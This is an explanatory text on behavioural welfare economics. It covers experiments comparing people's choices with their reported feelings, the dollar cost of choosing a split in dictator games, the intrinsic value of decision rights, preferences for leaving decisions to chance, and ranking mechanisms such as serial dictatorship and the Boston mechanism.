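Benjamin and colleagues compared each medical student's ranking of residency programmes with the same student's predictions of happiness in them, made with nearly the same information. Students knowingly ranked some programmes above others in which they expected to be happier. Poor predictions, which economists often use to explain gaps between people's choices and their later happiness, therefore cannot explain this gap.

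For some features, it is hard to call this a mistake. A partner's wishes had about three times as much weight in students' rankings as in their ladder ratings, and more than four times as much as in their ratings of daily happiness. Someone who accepts a duller hospital so that her husband can keep his job knows what will make her happy, but has decided that his life matters too.

Prestige is a less clear case. A student may want to train at a famous hospital because she values being an excellent surgeon, whether or not it makes her happier. She may also be swayed by the name when she fills in the form, and care about it much less on a night shift. Fewer than 1% of the students said their ranking had been a mistake, but the students were asked within weeks of submitting it, before they had started the job.

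A choice is more credible if people keep to it once they see clearly what it involves. People don't keep to their preference for the long cold-water trial, since almost nobody chooses it from a written record. The medical students' choices are more credible because they had months to deliberate and plenty of advice. However, nobody showed them the gap between their rankings and their own predictions of happiness and asked whether they wanted to change anything.

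The two sides of this debate disagree less than the examples suggest. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only after a separate judgment that experienced utility is the right standard, and they do not think it is the right standard for every human outcome. Benjamin and colleagues take no position on whether choices or well-being should guide policy, but they advise against mistaking one for the other.

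A planner who places students in hospitals without consulting them faces a further difficulty. The students predicted their lives in programmes they had already ranked, so their ratings may include satisfaction at getting a first choice or disappointment at getting a fourth. The ratings are also only predictions, and some evidence suggests that real experience would widen the gap. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied housing lotteries, which assign people a place to live, and found that social life was more strongly related to the happiness people experienced than to the happiness they had expected.

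### The Aggregation Problem

Bernheim and colleagues raise an objection to well-being surveys, which they call the Aggregation Problem, that would hold even if every answer were accurate. A person has many feelings at once, such as hunger, anger and elation, and they change over time and depend on how events turn out. To say how well off she is, someone has to combine these feelings into a single number, and the feelings themselves don't determine how.

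Suppose that Mina can spend an evening in one of two ways. One leaves her tired but not very hungry, and the other leaves her hungry but fairly rested:

| | Hunger | Fatigue | Equal weights | Hunger counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening A | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Evening B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

The scores measure discomfort, so lower is better. Evening B is better if hunger and fatigue count equally, but evening A is better if hunger counts double. Mina's hunger and fatigue are the same in either calculation, and neither sensation determines the right weights.

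A survey that asks how happy she was doesn't avoid the problem, because she then does the weighting herself, based on what she takes "happy" to mean. She may leave out hunger because she thinks of it as physical, although she would pay a lot to avoid it. Bernheim and colleagues consider it arbitrary to let the meaning of a word decide how well off someone is. They also point out that people often reject that standard in their choices, and cite the medical students as evidence.

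The economists' own solution is to ask people about separate feelings and infer the weight of each from choices. In their experiment with divisions of money, these weights ranked combinations of feelings differently than people's reported happiness and satisfaction did. Other feelings also helped predict people's choices, even after the economists allowed for errors in the reports, so neither happiness nor satisfaction summed up everything that mattered to the participants.

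Kahneman and colleagues defend well-being surveys by comparing pleasure and pain with temperature. Pleasures differ in kind, but people easily recognise what they have in common, and they can tell when a moment is neither good nor bad. There is also evidence that people use similar scales, since doctors' ratings of their patients' discomfort during a colonoscopy had a correlation of 0.67 with the patients' own. This defence is convincing for a few minutes of pain, when one sensation dominates, but much weaker for a year in a new job or for Mina's evening.

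Another reply is that surveys could ask better questions. The medical students' answers about the ladder were closer to their choices than their answers about daily happiness. In a separate study of hypothetical choices, three members of the team and another colleague found that questions about the happiness of a person's whole family may match choices more closely than the usual questions about that person alone. Benjamin and colleagues accept that an index covering everything people consider when they decide should, in principle, match their choices quite well. But economists would have to know what to include and how much weight to give each item, and Benjamin and colleagues could work out the weights in their own study only because they had the students' rankings.

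Surveys can also be useful without fully measuring what people want. Benjamin and colleagues suggest reading the trade-offs in survey data as facts about what produces well-being, much as medical research shows what produces health. A government would benefit from knowing that social life does more for residents' happiness than prestige does, even if residents also care about prestige.

The strongest reply is that choices are not a neutral way of combining feelings either. The students with cold hands chose as if an extra half-minute of milder pain were an improvement. An economist who used their choices to estimate how much each second of pain matters would conclude that some extra pain is good for people. This error is less likely when people choose between options a researcher describes side by side, as Bernheim and colleagues did with money, because people who see two records of pain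 together rarely overlook that one lasts longer.

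## Dividing money yourself or letting a computer divide it

Once economists have used people's choices to weight their feelings, they can apply the same weights to feelings about outcomes that nobody chose. Bernheim and colleagues tried this on Norma's problem of sharing money with somebody else. They compared splits that people chose with the same splits assigned by a computer.

In August and September 2021, 2,800 people took part through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The economists dropped 60 of them, mostly because they failed an attention check or had technical problems.

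### Seven games and eight assigned splits

Each participant made seven decisions of a kind known as the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Every game offered two splits:

| Game | More equal split (participant, partner) | Less equal split (participant, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00, $0.50 | $4.00, nothing |
| 2 | $2.00, $1.00 | $4.00, nothing |
| 3 | $2.00, $1.50 | $4.00, nothing |
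| 4 | $2.00, $2.00 | $4.00, nothing |
| 5 | $2.00, $2.00 | $3.50, nothing |
| 6 | $2.00, $2.00 | $3.00, nothing |
| 7 | $2.00, $2.00 | $2.50, nothing |

In game 1, where sharing cost the participant $2 and gave the partner only 50 cents, 32% chose the more equal split, compared with 83% in game 7, where sharing cost 50 cents and gave the partner $2.

Participants also saw the eight different splits in the table one at a time, as divisions that a computer had picked. Most saw only the split, but about a fifth also saw the alternative that the computer had not picked.

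After each decision, whether they or the computer made it, participants rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) how happy, guilty and proud they felt, how fair and how unfair the outcome seemed, and how satisfied they were with the money and with the study as a whole. They rated both how they felt at the time and how they expected to feel after the study. In the dictator games, they also rated how they would have felt with the option they turned down. Each participant was paid real money for one randomly drawn outcome, so any particular split had about a 3% chance of being paid.

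### From feelings to dollars

Bernheim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and gave each option a score:

v = β₁ × guilt + β₂ × pride + … + β₇ × satisfaction

They assumed that somebody deciding between options A and B picks A with probability

exp(v(A)) / (exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)))

The probability is one half if the scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's score pulls ahead. It never reaches 1, which leaves room for slips and for feelings that the seven questions miss. The economists then found the weights (the βs) that best fit the dictator-game choices of 2,365 participants:

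| Feeling | Weight | Value of one extra point on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | −0.85 | −$0.46 |
| Pride | 0.08 | $0.04 |
| Financial satisfaction | 1.85 | $1.01 |
| Sense of fairness | 0.13 | $0.07 |
| Sense of unfairness | −0.66 | −$0.36 |
| Happiness | 2.05 | $1.11 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.60 | $1.41 |

Each weight measures what a feeling adds when the other six stay the same. Pride seems to add almost nothing, but its weight rises to 0.58 if happiness and satisfaction are left out of the calculation. People probably do care about pride, mainly because it makes them happier.

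The economists applied the same weights to the ratings of the computer's splits, so chosen and assigned splits were scored on the same scale. To convert scores into dollars, they used the splits in which the computer gave the participant between $2.50 and $4 and the partner nothing. The average score for these splits rose by 0.46 for each extra dollar, so a difference of 0.46 is worth $1. An outcome's dollar value is the amount that would be equally good for the participant if the computer assigned it and gave the partner nothing. Economists call this value money-metric utility.

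Suppose Hana keeps $4, leaves her partner with nothing, and rates her guilt at 3. When the computer assigns her the same split, she rates her guilt at 1, and her other ratings do not change. The two extra points of guilt lower the value of the split to her by about 92 cents, so taking the $4 herself is only as good for her as having the computer assign her $3.08.

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem does not rule out this method, because the method uses people's reports as well as their choices. The two splits in a dictator game cause different amounts of guilt, so choices between them can show how much people mind guilt. Choices cannot show how much guilt people would feel if somebody else decided, but people can report that.

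### Do the weights carry over?

The method would give wrong answers if participants adjusted their ratings to justify what they had just done. For example, somebody who has kept $4 may play down their guilt. Bernheim and colleagues therefore asked a separate group, 187 of whom they could analyse, to rate both options before deciding. The ratings and weights were much the same as in the first group.

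Noise in the ratings could also distort the results. If only happiness mattered but people rated it carelessly, guilt could seem to matter merely because it helps to predict true happiness. The economists corrected for this by predicting each person's current ratings from their ratings in the previous game, and the weights hardly changed. This correction assumes that errors in successive games are unrelated, but a second test without that assumption also rejected the idea that only happiness or only satisfaction matters.

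The seven ratings may also leave out a feeling that affects choices. If so, participants would choose one type of split more often than their scores predicted. The economists tested this by adding a constant to the formula, which should be zero if nothing is missing. It was −0.29, meaning that participants took the larger sum more often than their reported feelings explain. The economists call this small, but a dollar is worth 0.46 on the same scale, so the constant equals about 60 cents, as much as some of the study's main effects. When comparing a chosen split with the same split assigned, the missing motive cancels out if it is equally strong in both cases, but the study has no evidence that it is.

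The economists also note that two combinations of the seven ratings account for 73% of the variation in them and predict choices nearly as well as all seven. This shows that the seven questions overlap. The economists also take it as a sign that further questions would have added little, but it doesn't show what a question they didn't ask might have added.

The most important assumption is that the weights are the same when the computer decides. The economists estimated the weights again from the opt-out games described below and used them to predict choices in the dictator games accurately. Only the weight on financial satisfaction differed significantly, rising from 1.85 to 2.94. But both sets of weights come from participants' choices. When the computer assigns a split, there is no choice to predict, so no similar test is possible.

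The economists expect the weights to carry over because, in their view, menus matter to people only through the feelings they cause. If that is true, a given set of feelings is equally good however it came about. Norman, the taxpayer who never heard about the flood, would be a counterexample, because he cares about something that never affects his feelings. That exception seems minor when people are dividing a few dollars. A more practical worry is that people may use the rating scale differently in the two situations. They might rate themselves "happy" more readily after a windfall than after a decision, or admit to less guilt when they are responsible for the outcome. The method still works if people misreport in the same way in both situations, but not if they misreport more in one than in the other.

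### What choosing cost

Participants who chose a less equal split would have been better off by an average of $1.03 if the computer had assigned them the same split (95% confidence interval $0.88 to $1.19). Those who chose a more equal split would have been better off by an average of $0.37 ($0.24 to $0.50).

These averages cover only the people who picked each split, and those who would have felt worst about keeping the money tended not to keep it. For participants as a whole, including those who turned the money down, choosing to keep $4 was worth $2.68 in game 1 and $2.31 in game 4, compared with $4 when the computer assigned it. Having to choose it would therefore have lowered its value to the average person by $1.32 in game 1 and $1.69 in game 4.

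Guilt and a sense of unfairness were much stronger when participants took the larger sum themselves. The result for more equal splits is more surprising, because people should be proud of sharing. In the first version of their paper, Bernheim and colleagues report that participants felt prouder when they chose to share. But participants also expected to be happier and more satisfied, including financially, when the computer assigned the same split, and this outweighed the pride.

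Not knowing about the alternative explains at least part of that. Somebody who gets $2 from the computer may be content with it, while somebody who chose the same $2 has given up $4. More equal splits were worth $0.38 less to participants who saw the computer's alternative than to those who did not. The benefit of having the computer decide on a more equal split shrank to $0.17, which was not significantly different from zero. For less equal splits, seeing the alternative did not significantly change the assigned split's value, and having the computer decide was still worth $0.76. Not knowing about the alternative therefore explains much of the effect on people who shared, and responsibility or an audience explains most of the effect on people who did not.

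The alternatives also affected the value of chosen splits. Keeping $4 was worth less to participants when the partner would otherwise have received $2 than when the partner would have received 50 cents. Splitting $4 equally was worth $4.34 when the alternative was to keep $4, and $4.76 when it was to keep $2.50. Menu independence, under which each split would have the same value whatever the alternative, therefore fails even when people choose the split themselves.

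Getting $2 each could be worth more than $4 because values here are measured in money that the computer assigns while the partner gets nothing, and many people find such money unpleasant. A dollar that didn't leave the partner with nothing would presumably be worth more, and the effects of choosing would then look smaller in dollars. The scale also covers only sums between $2.50 and $4, so a value of $4.76 assumes that the same exchange rate holds above $4.

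### A planner who copies people's choices

Economists usually assume menu independence when they study policies, such as income taxes, that give each person a set of options. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that the assumption need not hold, since people may care about their own menus and even about other people's.

A planner who relies on the assumption would divide money for participants as they divide it themselves. According to Bernheim and colleagues, he would overvalue equality from the participants' point of view. On average, the advantage of the more equal split over the less equal one was $0.80 greater when participants chose than when the computer did. This is more than the $0.66 difference between $1.03 and $0.37 because it includes everyone's ratings of both splits, not just the one they picked.

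The mistake is more likely to change the planner's decision when the options are close. When participants rated their own decisions in game 4, the equal split was ahead by $2.03, so it would still be ahead after subtracting the average error of about $0.80. In game 3, the more equal split was ahead by only about $0.41. If the error in that game was close to the average, the typical participant would have been about 40 cents better off if the planner had given them the $4, even though they would have been better off sharing if they made the decision themselves. In the other five games, the gap in one direction or the other is probably too large for the error to matter to the average person.

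It can still matter to many individuals. The economists calculated what share of participants would be better off with the more equal split, first from participants' feelings about their own decisions and then from their feelings about the computer's. The planner would overestimate that share by 7% to a little over 15%, depending on the game. If the true share were 60%, for example, he would estimate it at 64% to 69%.

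All these values leave out the partner, who gets nothing from the less equal split whether the participant or the computer picks it. A planner who cares about both people may have good reason to share the money equally anyway, but he should not justify this by saying that participants' choices show how much they want an equal split.

### Paying people to leave

The experiment also tested the practice of valuing a decision by how much money people would accept to avoid it. About half of the participants could either play one of games 3, 4 and 5 or take a payment of $5, $4, $3.50 or $3 and leave. If they left, the partner got nothing and never learned that there had been a decision to make.

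Well over half of participants left when the payment was $5 or $4. Many still left for $3, even though they could have kept $3.50 or $4 by playing. An economist who priced the game from these choices would conclude that being made to play is worth the payment at which people are indifferent between leaving and playing.

That conclusion requires what Bernheim and colleagues call the Comparability Hypothesis, which is that people would opt out for a payment exactly when they would rather be assigned that payment than be assigned the game. They tested it by comparing the price from opt-out decisions with the value of the game according to their own method:

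| Game | Price from opt-out decisions | Value of being assigned the game | Value of playing when leaving is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.82 | $3.88 | $3.48 |
| 4 | $4.11 | $5.01 | $4.25 |
| 5 | $3.87 | $4.77 | $3.76 |

Opt-out prices are inaccurate for two reasons. First, leaving is a choice, and participants felt worse about leaving with $4 than about having the computer assign it to them. This discourages people from leaving, so the game looks more valuable than it is. Second, being able to leave makes playing less enjoyable, which encourages people to leave and makes the game look less valuable. In game 3 the two errors roughly cancelled out. In games 4 and 5 the second was larger, and the price was about 90 cents too low.

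If a government abolished game 4 and paid everybody $4.50 in compensation, people would gain 39 cents judging by the opt-out price, but lose 51 cents judging by the value of being assigned the game. Participants in this experiment mostly benefited from the opportunity to share, even though many of them would have paid to avoid it.

The same pattern appeared when the economists compared participants who saw the opt-out games first with participants who saw the dictator games first. In this comparison, the two figures for game 4 were $4.12 and $5.15. The gap therefore does not come from people comparing one type of game with the other. But it depends on the feelings-based method being correct, and $5.01 is well outside the range of sums used to convert feelings into dollars.

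### Choosing or being seen to choose

In the dictator games, partners learned the options and the participant's choice. When the computer decided, partners learned that the participant was not responsible. So the $1.03 may reflect discomfort at looking selfish to a stranger as well as at being selfish.

The opt-out games give some idea of how much an audience matters. A participant could leave quietly with $4, or play the game and keep $4. Each person got the same amount either way, and the participant chose it in both cases, but the partner found out only if the participant played. On average, participants valued leaving quietly $1.15 more than playing and keeping the $4. That difference is at least as large as the effect of choosing a less equal split, so an audience could explain most of it.

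The audience probably cannot explain the whole difference, since leaving quietly still felt worse than having the computer assign the same money. Participants who left had no audience, but they knew they had passed up a chance to share. The $1.15 also doesn't measure the effect of the audience alone, because someone who agrees to play and then keeps everything has turned down the partner more directly than someone who leaves. A cleaner experiment, which Bernheim and colleagues did not run, would keep the dictator game as it is and tell partners in both conditions only how much they had received.

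For a planner, it may not matter whether guilt or embarrassment is responsible, since both disappear if the planner decides. But the cause matters when the result is applied to other decisions. People who choose a pension or a medical treatment in private have no partner watching, so the loss of utility from choosing measured here may be a poor guide to those decisions.

The small stakes are another reason for caution. Nobody could gain more than $5 from a decision, and most splits were never paid out, so participants were mostly reporting how they would feel about a few dollars they were unlikely to receive. Larger sums might cause more guilt, or the money might matter so much more that guilt would have little effect.

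### Signing up and being signed up

Bernheim and colleagues turned to larger decisions in March 2025, with three surveys of 500 people each on Prolific, another online recruitment site. In the first survey, respondents listed an average of 3.4 important decisions that they avoid thinking about because of the emotions involved, and 58% listed at least one about money. In the second, 71% to 84% of respondents, depending on the topic, thought they would do better in their finances, health or career if they spent more time on decisions about them. Of those people, 45% to 49% gave emotional reasons for not doing so, such as stress or feeling overwhelmed, and 28% to 39% gave lack of time as a reason.

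The unpleasant feelings that planning causes can mislead someone who assigns people the plans they would choose themselves. Suppose one savings plan is worth 10 points to a woman and another is worth 8, but working out the first would cause her 3 points of worry and working out the second would cause none. She picks the second, because 8 is more than 10 − 3, but she would be better off with the first if somebody else worked it out for her. Letting her choose when to plan doesn't remove the worry, since respondents said that merely thinking about setting aside time to plan caused similar feelings, though usually a little weaker.

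Answers to other questions showed the opposite, a benefit from choosing. Respondents imagined that the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early rose from 10% to 30% to help people save. If they chose the higher penalty themselves, 44% thought it would make them better off, compared with only 19.3% if the government imposed it. They also expected much more anger and irritation if the government decided. The same was true of a programme of reminders to plan their finances, health or career, which they either signed up for or had to join by law. An economist who valued either policy by looking at people who volunteered for it would overstate the benefits of making it compulsory.

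The survey answers do not isolate the effect of choosing, however. A law applies to everybody, people cannot decline it, and they may distrust the government that passes it. Somebody who imagines signing up for a higher penalty may also imagine being the kind of person who wants one, much as the people who chose tea were those who liked it. Respondents also only imagined the policies. The economists did not estimate how much each feeling counts in these settings or convert the differences into dollars, so the surveys show that feelings about choosing probably matter in large decisions, but not how much.

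The third survey concerned a well-known experiment on charity collectors, in which Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues valued people's dislike of being asked for money by how far they went to avoid it. Respondents imagined a collector for a children's hospital coming to their door. In one scenario they could pretend to be out. In another they were at work and saw the visit later on a doorbell camera. They gave nothing in either case, but among the 184 respondents who said they would donate if they opened the door without expecting a collector, guilt was higher by more than 30% of the scale when they pretended to be out. A ban on collectors would be like being at work, so how far people go to avoid collectors does not show what a ban would be worth to them.

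As of May 2025, Kim listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*. IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists only one work that cites Bernheim and colleagues, and it is not a reply but a study relevant to the planner rather than the method. *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could restrict aid recipients' choices. The decisions these people made mostly reflected motives other than the recipients' welfare, including feelings about curtailing others' autonomy. They also misjudged what recipients wanted, and so imposed tighter restrictions than they intended. A human planner may therefore have feelings about choosing, unlike the computer in the sharing experiment.

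## Paying to keep a decision or to give it up

On average, people who divided money with a stranger would have been better off if a computer had divided it for them. In other experiments, people give up money to make a decision themselves. The two results are compatible because keeping money from a stranger makes people feel guilty, and most decisions don't cause guilt.

A manager's refusal to delegate doesn't show that she values the right to decide for its own sake, because she may expect her deputy to do a worse job or dislike the risk of relying on him. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a way to separate this intrinsic value from the value of the results that the right helps a person get.

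### Pricing a decision right

The participants were mostly students in Zurich, 104 in the main sessions and another 68 in control sessions a year later. They worked in pairs for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. One member of each pair, the principal, started each round with the right to run a project and could give that right to the other, the agent.

Whoever ran the project chose one of its two versions and an effort level of up to 100, which was the percentage chance of success. Only that person paid for the effort, in points. In one round, success in the version that favoured the principal gave her 220 points and the agent 190, while success in the other version gave her 190 and the agent 220. Failure gave each of them 100.

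Asking principals directly whether they wanted to delegate would have produced answers that depended on what they expected of the agent. The economists therefore had the agent commit privately to an effort level that would apply if he ended up in charge. Without seeing it, the principal named the lowest effort at which she would let him run the project. If his effort was at least that high, he ran it, and otherwise she ran it with an effort she had also set in advance.

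A principal's minimum cannot change the agent's effort, so she has no reason to misstate her minimum. If she sets it too high, she will sometimes keep a project she would rather hand over, and if she sets it too low, she will sometimes hand over one she would rather keep. Her minimum is therefore the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over.

Suppose that Petra cares only about her own average number of points. If she runs the project herself, her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points:

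| | Chance of success | Petra's points if it succeeds | Petra's points if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra runs it with an effort of 60 | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| The agent runs it with an effort of 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| The agent runs it with an effort of 50 | 50% | 190 | 100 | 145 |

If she doesn't value running the project in itself, she sets her minimum at 40. If she sets it at 50, she is indifferent between 136 points with control and 145 without it, so control is worth 9 points to her, or about half a Swiss franc.

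Real principals may dislike risk or care about what the agent earns, so an economist can't just compare averages. Bartling and colleagues therefore had each principal put a price on her own gambles in a separate task. She saw the 20 gambles that her choices had created, in random order, with no mention of projects or agents. For each one, she stated the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. Each gamble also paid another participant, as the project had paid the agent, so any feelings about fairness affected both prices. The intrinsic value of control is then whatever makes up the difference:

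price of the gamble with control + intrinsic value of control = price of the gamble without control

On average, principals put a 16.7% higher value on the gamble they would have got by delegating than on the gamble they got by keeping control. Most put a positive value on control, and those who valued it highly in one round tended to do so in others.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain the premium, because it appeared consistently across all ten rounds. A principal who couldn't work out a sensible minimum might have set it at 50 every time. If Petra did this, she would seem to value control in the rounds where her best minimum was 40 and to dislike it in the rounds where it was 60. The method does assume that people value a gamble the same way when they name a price for it as when they set a minimum.

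Payoffs were exactly twice as high in five of the rounds as in the other five. Principals valued control more when payoffs were higher, which suggests that its value is more than a small fixed bonus for being in charge. They also valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's, so they were apparently not paying for the pleasure of overruling somebody. The economists had suspected that control would be valued more when the agent wanted something different, since some political theorists define power as getting one's way against opposition.

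### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured a similar preference with a quiz. Participants estimated their chances of answering some questions correctly and a partner's chances of answering others. They then chose between a bet that paid only if they answered a question correctly and a bet that paid only if the partner did. By their own estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings.

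The estimates are needed because people tend to overrate their own abilities, and someone who does may bet on herself just to make money. Her bet is evidence that she will pay for control only if she thinks it is a bad one. Each bet paid $20 or nothing, so attitudes to risk could not affect the choice.

In a 2012 version of the paper, based on 108 participants, Owens and colleagues also analysed individuals. Of the 84 people they could analyse, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed price for control, accepting worse odds only up to some limit. Under the stricter of two estimation methods, that price was zero for 45 people. Another 18 gave up an average of about $3 in expected earnings to rely on themselves, and six gave up money to rely on their partner. The average premium of $0.62 therefore came from about a quarter of the group. Under the looser method, the average premium was $1.19 and most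 people had a positive price.

These figures are probably too low. To reward honest estimates, the economists used a procedure in which a higher estimate made participants more likely to be paid for their own answer and less likely to be paid by a random draw. Someone who likes to rely on herself would therefore overstate her chances, and her later bets on herself would seem to have a higher expected payoff than they did. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* describes a way to avoid this problem, in which people choose between betting on themselves in one task and betting on themselves in another.

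Participants in the quiz experiment paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, and made no decisions on anyone else's behalf. This is narrower than the right to run a project, but it may be the main thing people want from such a right. Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports experiments in France and Japan that tested power, independence from others and self-reliance as possible motives. People in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive.

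### Leaving it to a coin

*Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) studies people who seem to want to give up a decision. In one experiment, described in a 2014 version of the paper, 69 students in Berlin could choose either a €14 Starbucks voucher plus a €10 Amazon voucher or a €19 Starbucks voucher. They chose twice, knowing that the first choice would count with 60% probability and the second with 40%. A student who preferred one prize should have picked it both times, but 28% picked each prize once and so left the result to chance.

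These students might have been indifferent or changed their minds at random. To check, the economists had another 68 students choose only once, and 81% of them took the package with the Amazon voucher. If the first group had changed their minds at random, about the same share of their second answers would have been for that package, but only 64% were. Students also tended to put the more popular prize first, where it had the better chance of counting.

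In another experiment, the prizes were a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. When students chose twice, 28% mixed their answers. When they saw the same possibilities as a list of four options, two of which were explicit lotteries, 53% chose a lottery.

Dwenger and colleagues explain these results by responsibility aversion. Suppose a student picks the Starbucks voucher over the Amazon voucher and then finds that the café near her has closed. She has only herself to blame, whereas she could have blamed the coin if a coin flip had given her the voucher. This explanation is close to Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, but adds that a random device relieves people of regret.

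The explanation fits, but others are possible. It predicts that students would choose the same number of lotteries under both ways of presenting the voucher choice, and they did not. Some students may have picked a mixture because it looked like a compromise on a list of four. The vouchers were also worth about the same to a typical student, and only one student in 20 received a prize, so students lost almost nothing by leaving the choice to chance. These students also kept part of the decision, since they chose how likely each prize would be.

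The stakes are much higher in German university admissions. Applicants for medicine and a few related subjects submit several rankings of universities at the same time. One ranking counts in an early round for applicants with the best grades, and another counts in a later round based mainly on grades. Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64% submitted rankings that differed from one another.

Many of them had good reasons. In the early round, an applicant may do better by leaving out a university that is sure to reject her, or by listing only her favourites and waiting for the later round. Dwenger and colleagues therefore kept only the 8,508 applicants who had no such reason and for whom both rankings mattered. Of these, 14% still submitted contradictory rankings.

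Contradicting themselves reduced applicants' chances of getting the university they wanted. The economists could calculate this loss for the first three of the seven waves of applications in the data. In those waves, 66% of the applicants who contradicted themselves got the university at the top of their later ranking, and 87% would have got it if they had submitted that ranking in both rounds. This calculation assumes that the later ranking shows what they really wanted, but the economists also found significant losses when they used the early ranking instead.

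None of these applicants tossed a coin, and some may have misunderstood a complicated system. Their excellent grades make confusion less likely, but Dwenger and colleagues cannot rule out mistaken beliefs. The voucher experiments are simple enough to avoid that problem, though they involve little money. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that some people want to avoid deciding, but they don't show how much those people would pay to do so. Dwenger and colleagues cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which a significant share of participants paid for a coin flip between two gambles.

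In some experiments, people can pay to postpone a decision but not to avoid it. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants choosing between gambles can select "I'm not choosing now" at a cost of 50p. If that problem comes up for payment, they must choose at the end of the session.

The same people may pay for control in one situation and leave things to chance in another. In Zurich, giving up the decision meant handing it to a stranger with their own interests, while in Berlin it meant handing it to a random draw. The quiz and the project also gave participants something to do well, whereas people who pick a voucher have little to be proud of but can still regret their choice.

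### The price of control and the loss of it

Suppose that Pia and Rolf both behave like Petra when she sets her minimum at 50. Each gives up 9 points to stay in charge, but for different reasons:

| | Pia | Rolf |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from running the project | 9 | 0 |
| Shame at having handed it over | 0 | 9 |
| Resentment if somebody takes it away | 6 | 0 |
| Price paid to keep it | 9 | 9 |
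| Loss if somebody takes it away | 15 | 0 |

Pia likes running things. Rolf gets no pleasure from it, but he thinks it is lazy to pass a job to someone else. If a new rule puts the agent in charge, Rolf loses nothing because he has nothing to be ashamed of, while Pia loses her satisfaction and feels resentful. An economist who inferred the loss from the price would put it at 9 points for both of them, which is too high for Rolf and too low for Pia.

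Bernheim and colleagues list both the Zurich experiment and the quiz among the studies that implicitly assume that no such differences exist. Their proof about choices between menus implies that no further choices would distinguish Pia from Rolf.

The price is still useful for predicting choices. Bartling and colleagues suggest that workers may accept lower pay for jobs that give them more say, and mention evidence that entrepreneurs and scientists do so. An employer needs the price to work out how much less she could offer for such a job, because applicants will choose between her job and others. But if she takes away her current employees' say in their work, the price doesn't measure how much worse off they will be. Her employees are also a selected group, since people who care most about autonomy tend to look for jobs that offer it.

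Bartling and colleagues' theory distinguishes three situations: a person has the right to decide, somebody else has it, or nobody does. Their 16.7% premium is for having the right rather than somebody else having it. It therefore doesn't cover a student whose room is assigned by lottery, for whom the relevant comparison is with nobody having the right.

The size of the difference depends on what people dislike about losing control. If Ferreira is right that they want to rely on themselves, losing a decision to a lottery should bother them about as much as losing it to an official. But *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes an experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoff. People with that preference might not mind a lottery at all.

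People may also value control more once they have it, which would matter for policies that take away choices people already make. *Establishing Properties of the Control Premium* (2019), the registration of a laboratory experiment, includes a test for this. Evidence for this effect is still limited.

Researchers could measure the loss directly by adding an override to the Zurich experiment. After each principal had set her minimum, the computer would ignore it in some randomly chosen rounds. In some of these it would put the agent in charge, and in the others it would draw the effort level at random, so that nobody was in charge. Principals would rate their satisfaction, shame and resentment after these rounds and after the rounds in which their minimum had determined who was in charge. Researchers could then combine the ratings using weights inferred from choices, as in the experiment on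 dividing money, to get a loss in points that they could compare with the price.

Comparing principals who had set the same minimum would prevent a selection effect. If those who paid most to keep control also lost most when the computer removed it, and the two amounts were about equal, economists could reasonably use prices in place of losses in similar settings. If the group contained many people like Rolf, the price would be a poor guide to the loss. Owens and colleagues' questionnaire can't settle this because it measures how much people like being in control in general, and Pia and Rolf might both say that they like it a lot.

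The same override would work for people who prefer not to decide. Some students who chose a lottery between vouchers could instead be assigned a voucher and rate how they felt about it. If they were as content as students who got the same voucher from the lottery they chose, this would support the idea that they wanted to be free of responsibility. If they were less content, part of what they valued was choosing the lottery.

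## Receiving goods through a ranking mechanism

The German applicants for medicine ranked universities, and a rule turned everybody's rankings into places. Economists call such a rule a matching mechanism. Many cities use one to fill schools, and American hospitals use one to fill residencies. A person who gets a place this way has less say in the outcome than the student who picks room 12, but more than the student who gets it by lottery. If choosing an outcome changes its value, ranking it may do so too. A family might be happier with a school it ranked first than with the same school if it had ranked it fourth.

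### Two rules for three goods

Suppose Iris, Tom and Zoe have to share out a backpack, a water bottle and a mug. Each values the backpack at 10, the bottle at 8 and the mug at 1, and each hands in a ranking.

Under random serial dictatorship, a computer puts the three people in a random order. The first person gets the top item on her list, the second gets the remaining item he ranked highest, and the third gets what is left. If everybody ranks the goods by value and the order is Iris, Tom, Zoe, Iris gets the backpack, Tom gets the bottle and Zoe gets the mug.

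The Boston mechanism, which that city's schools once used, considers only first choices in the first round and settles ties by a random draw. People who got nothing go on to a second round, which considers only their second choices, and so on. With the lists above, each person again has an equal chance of each good, worth (10 + 8 + 1) / 3 = 6.33 on average. But Zoe can get the bottle, worth 8, for certain by putting it first, since nobody else has done so.

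Under serial dictatorship the same trick would leave her worse off. She would get the bottle if she came first or second in the order and the mug if she came last, for an average of (8 + 8 + 1) / 3 = 5.67. Her list determines which of the remaining goods she gets when her turn comes, but it doesn't affect which goods remain, so she may as well list them in the order she likes them. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by ranking untruthfully, whatever the others do. Serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, but the Boston mechanism is not.

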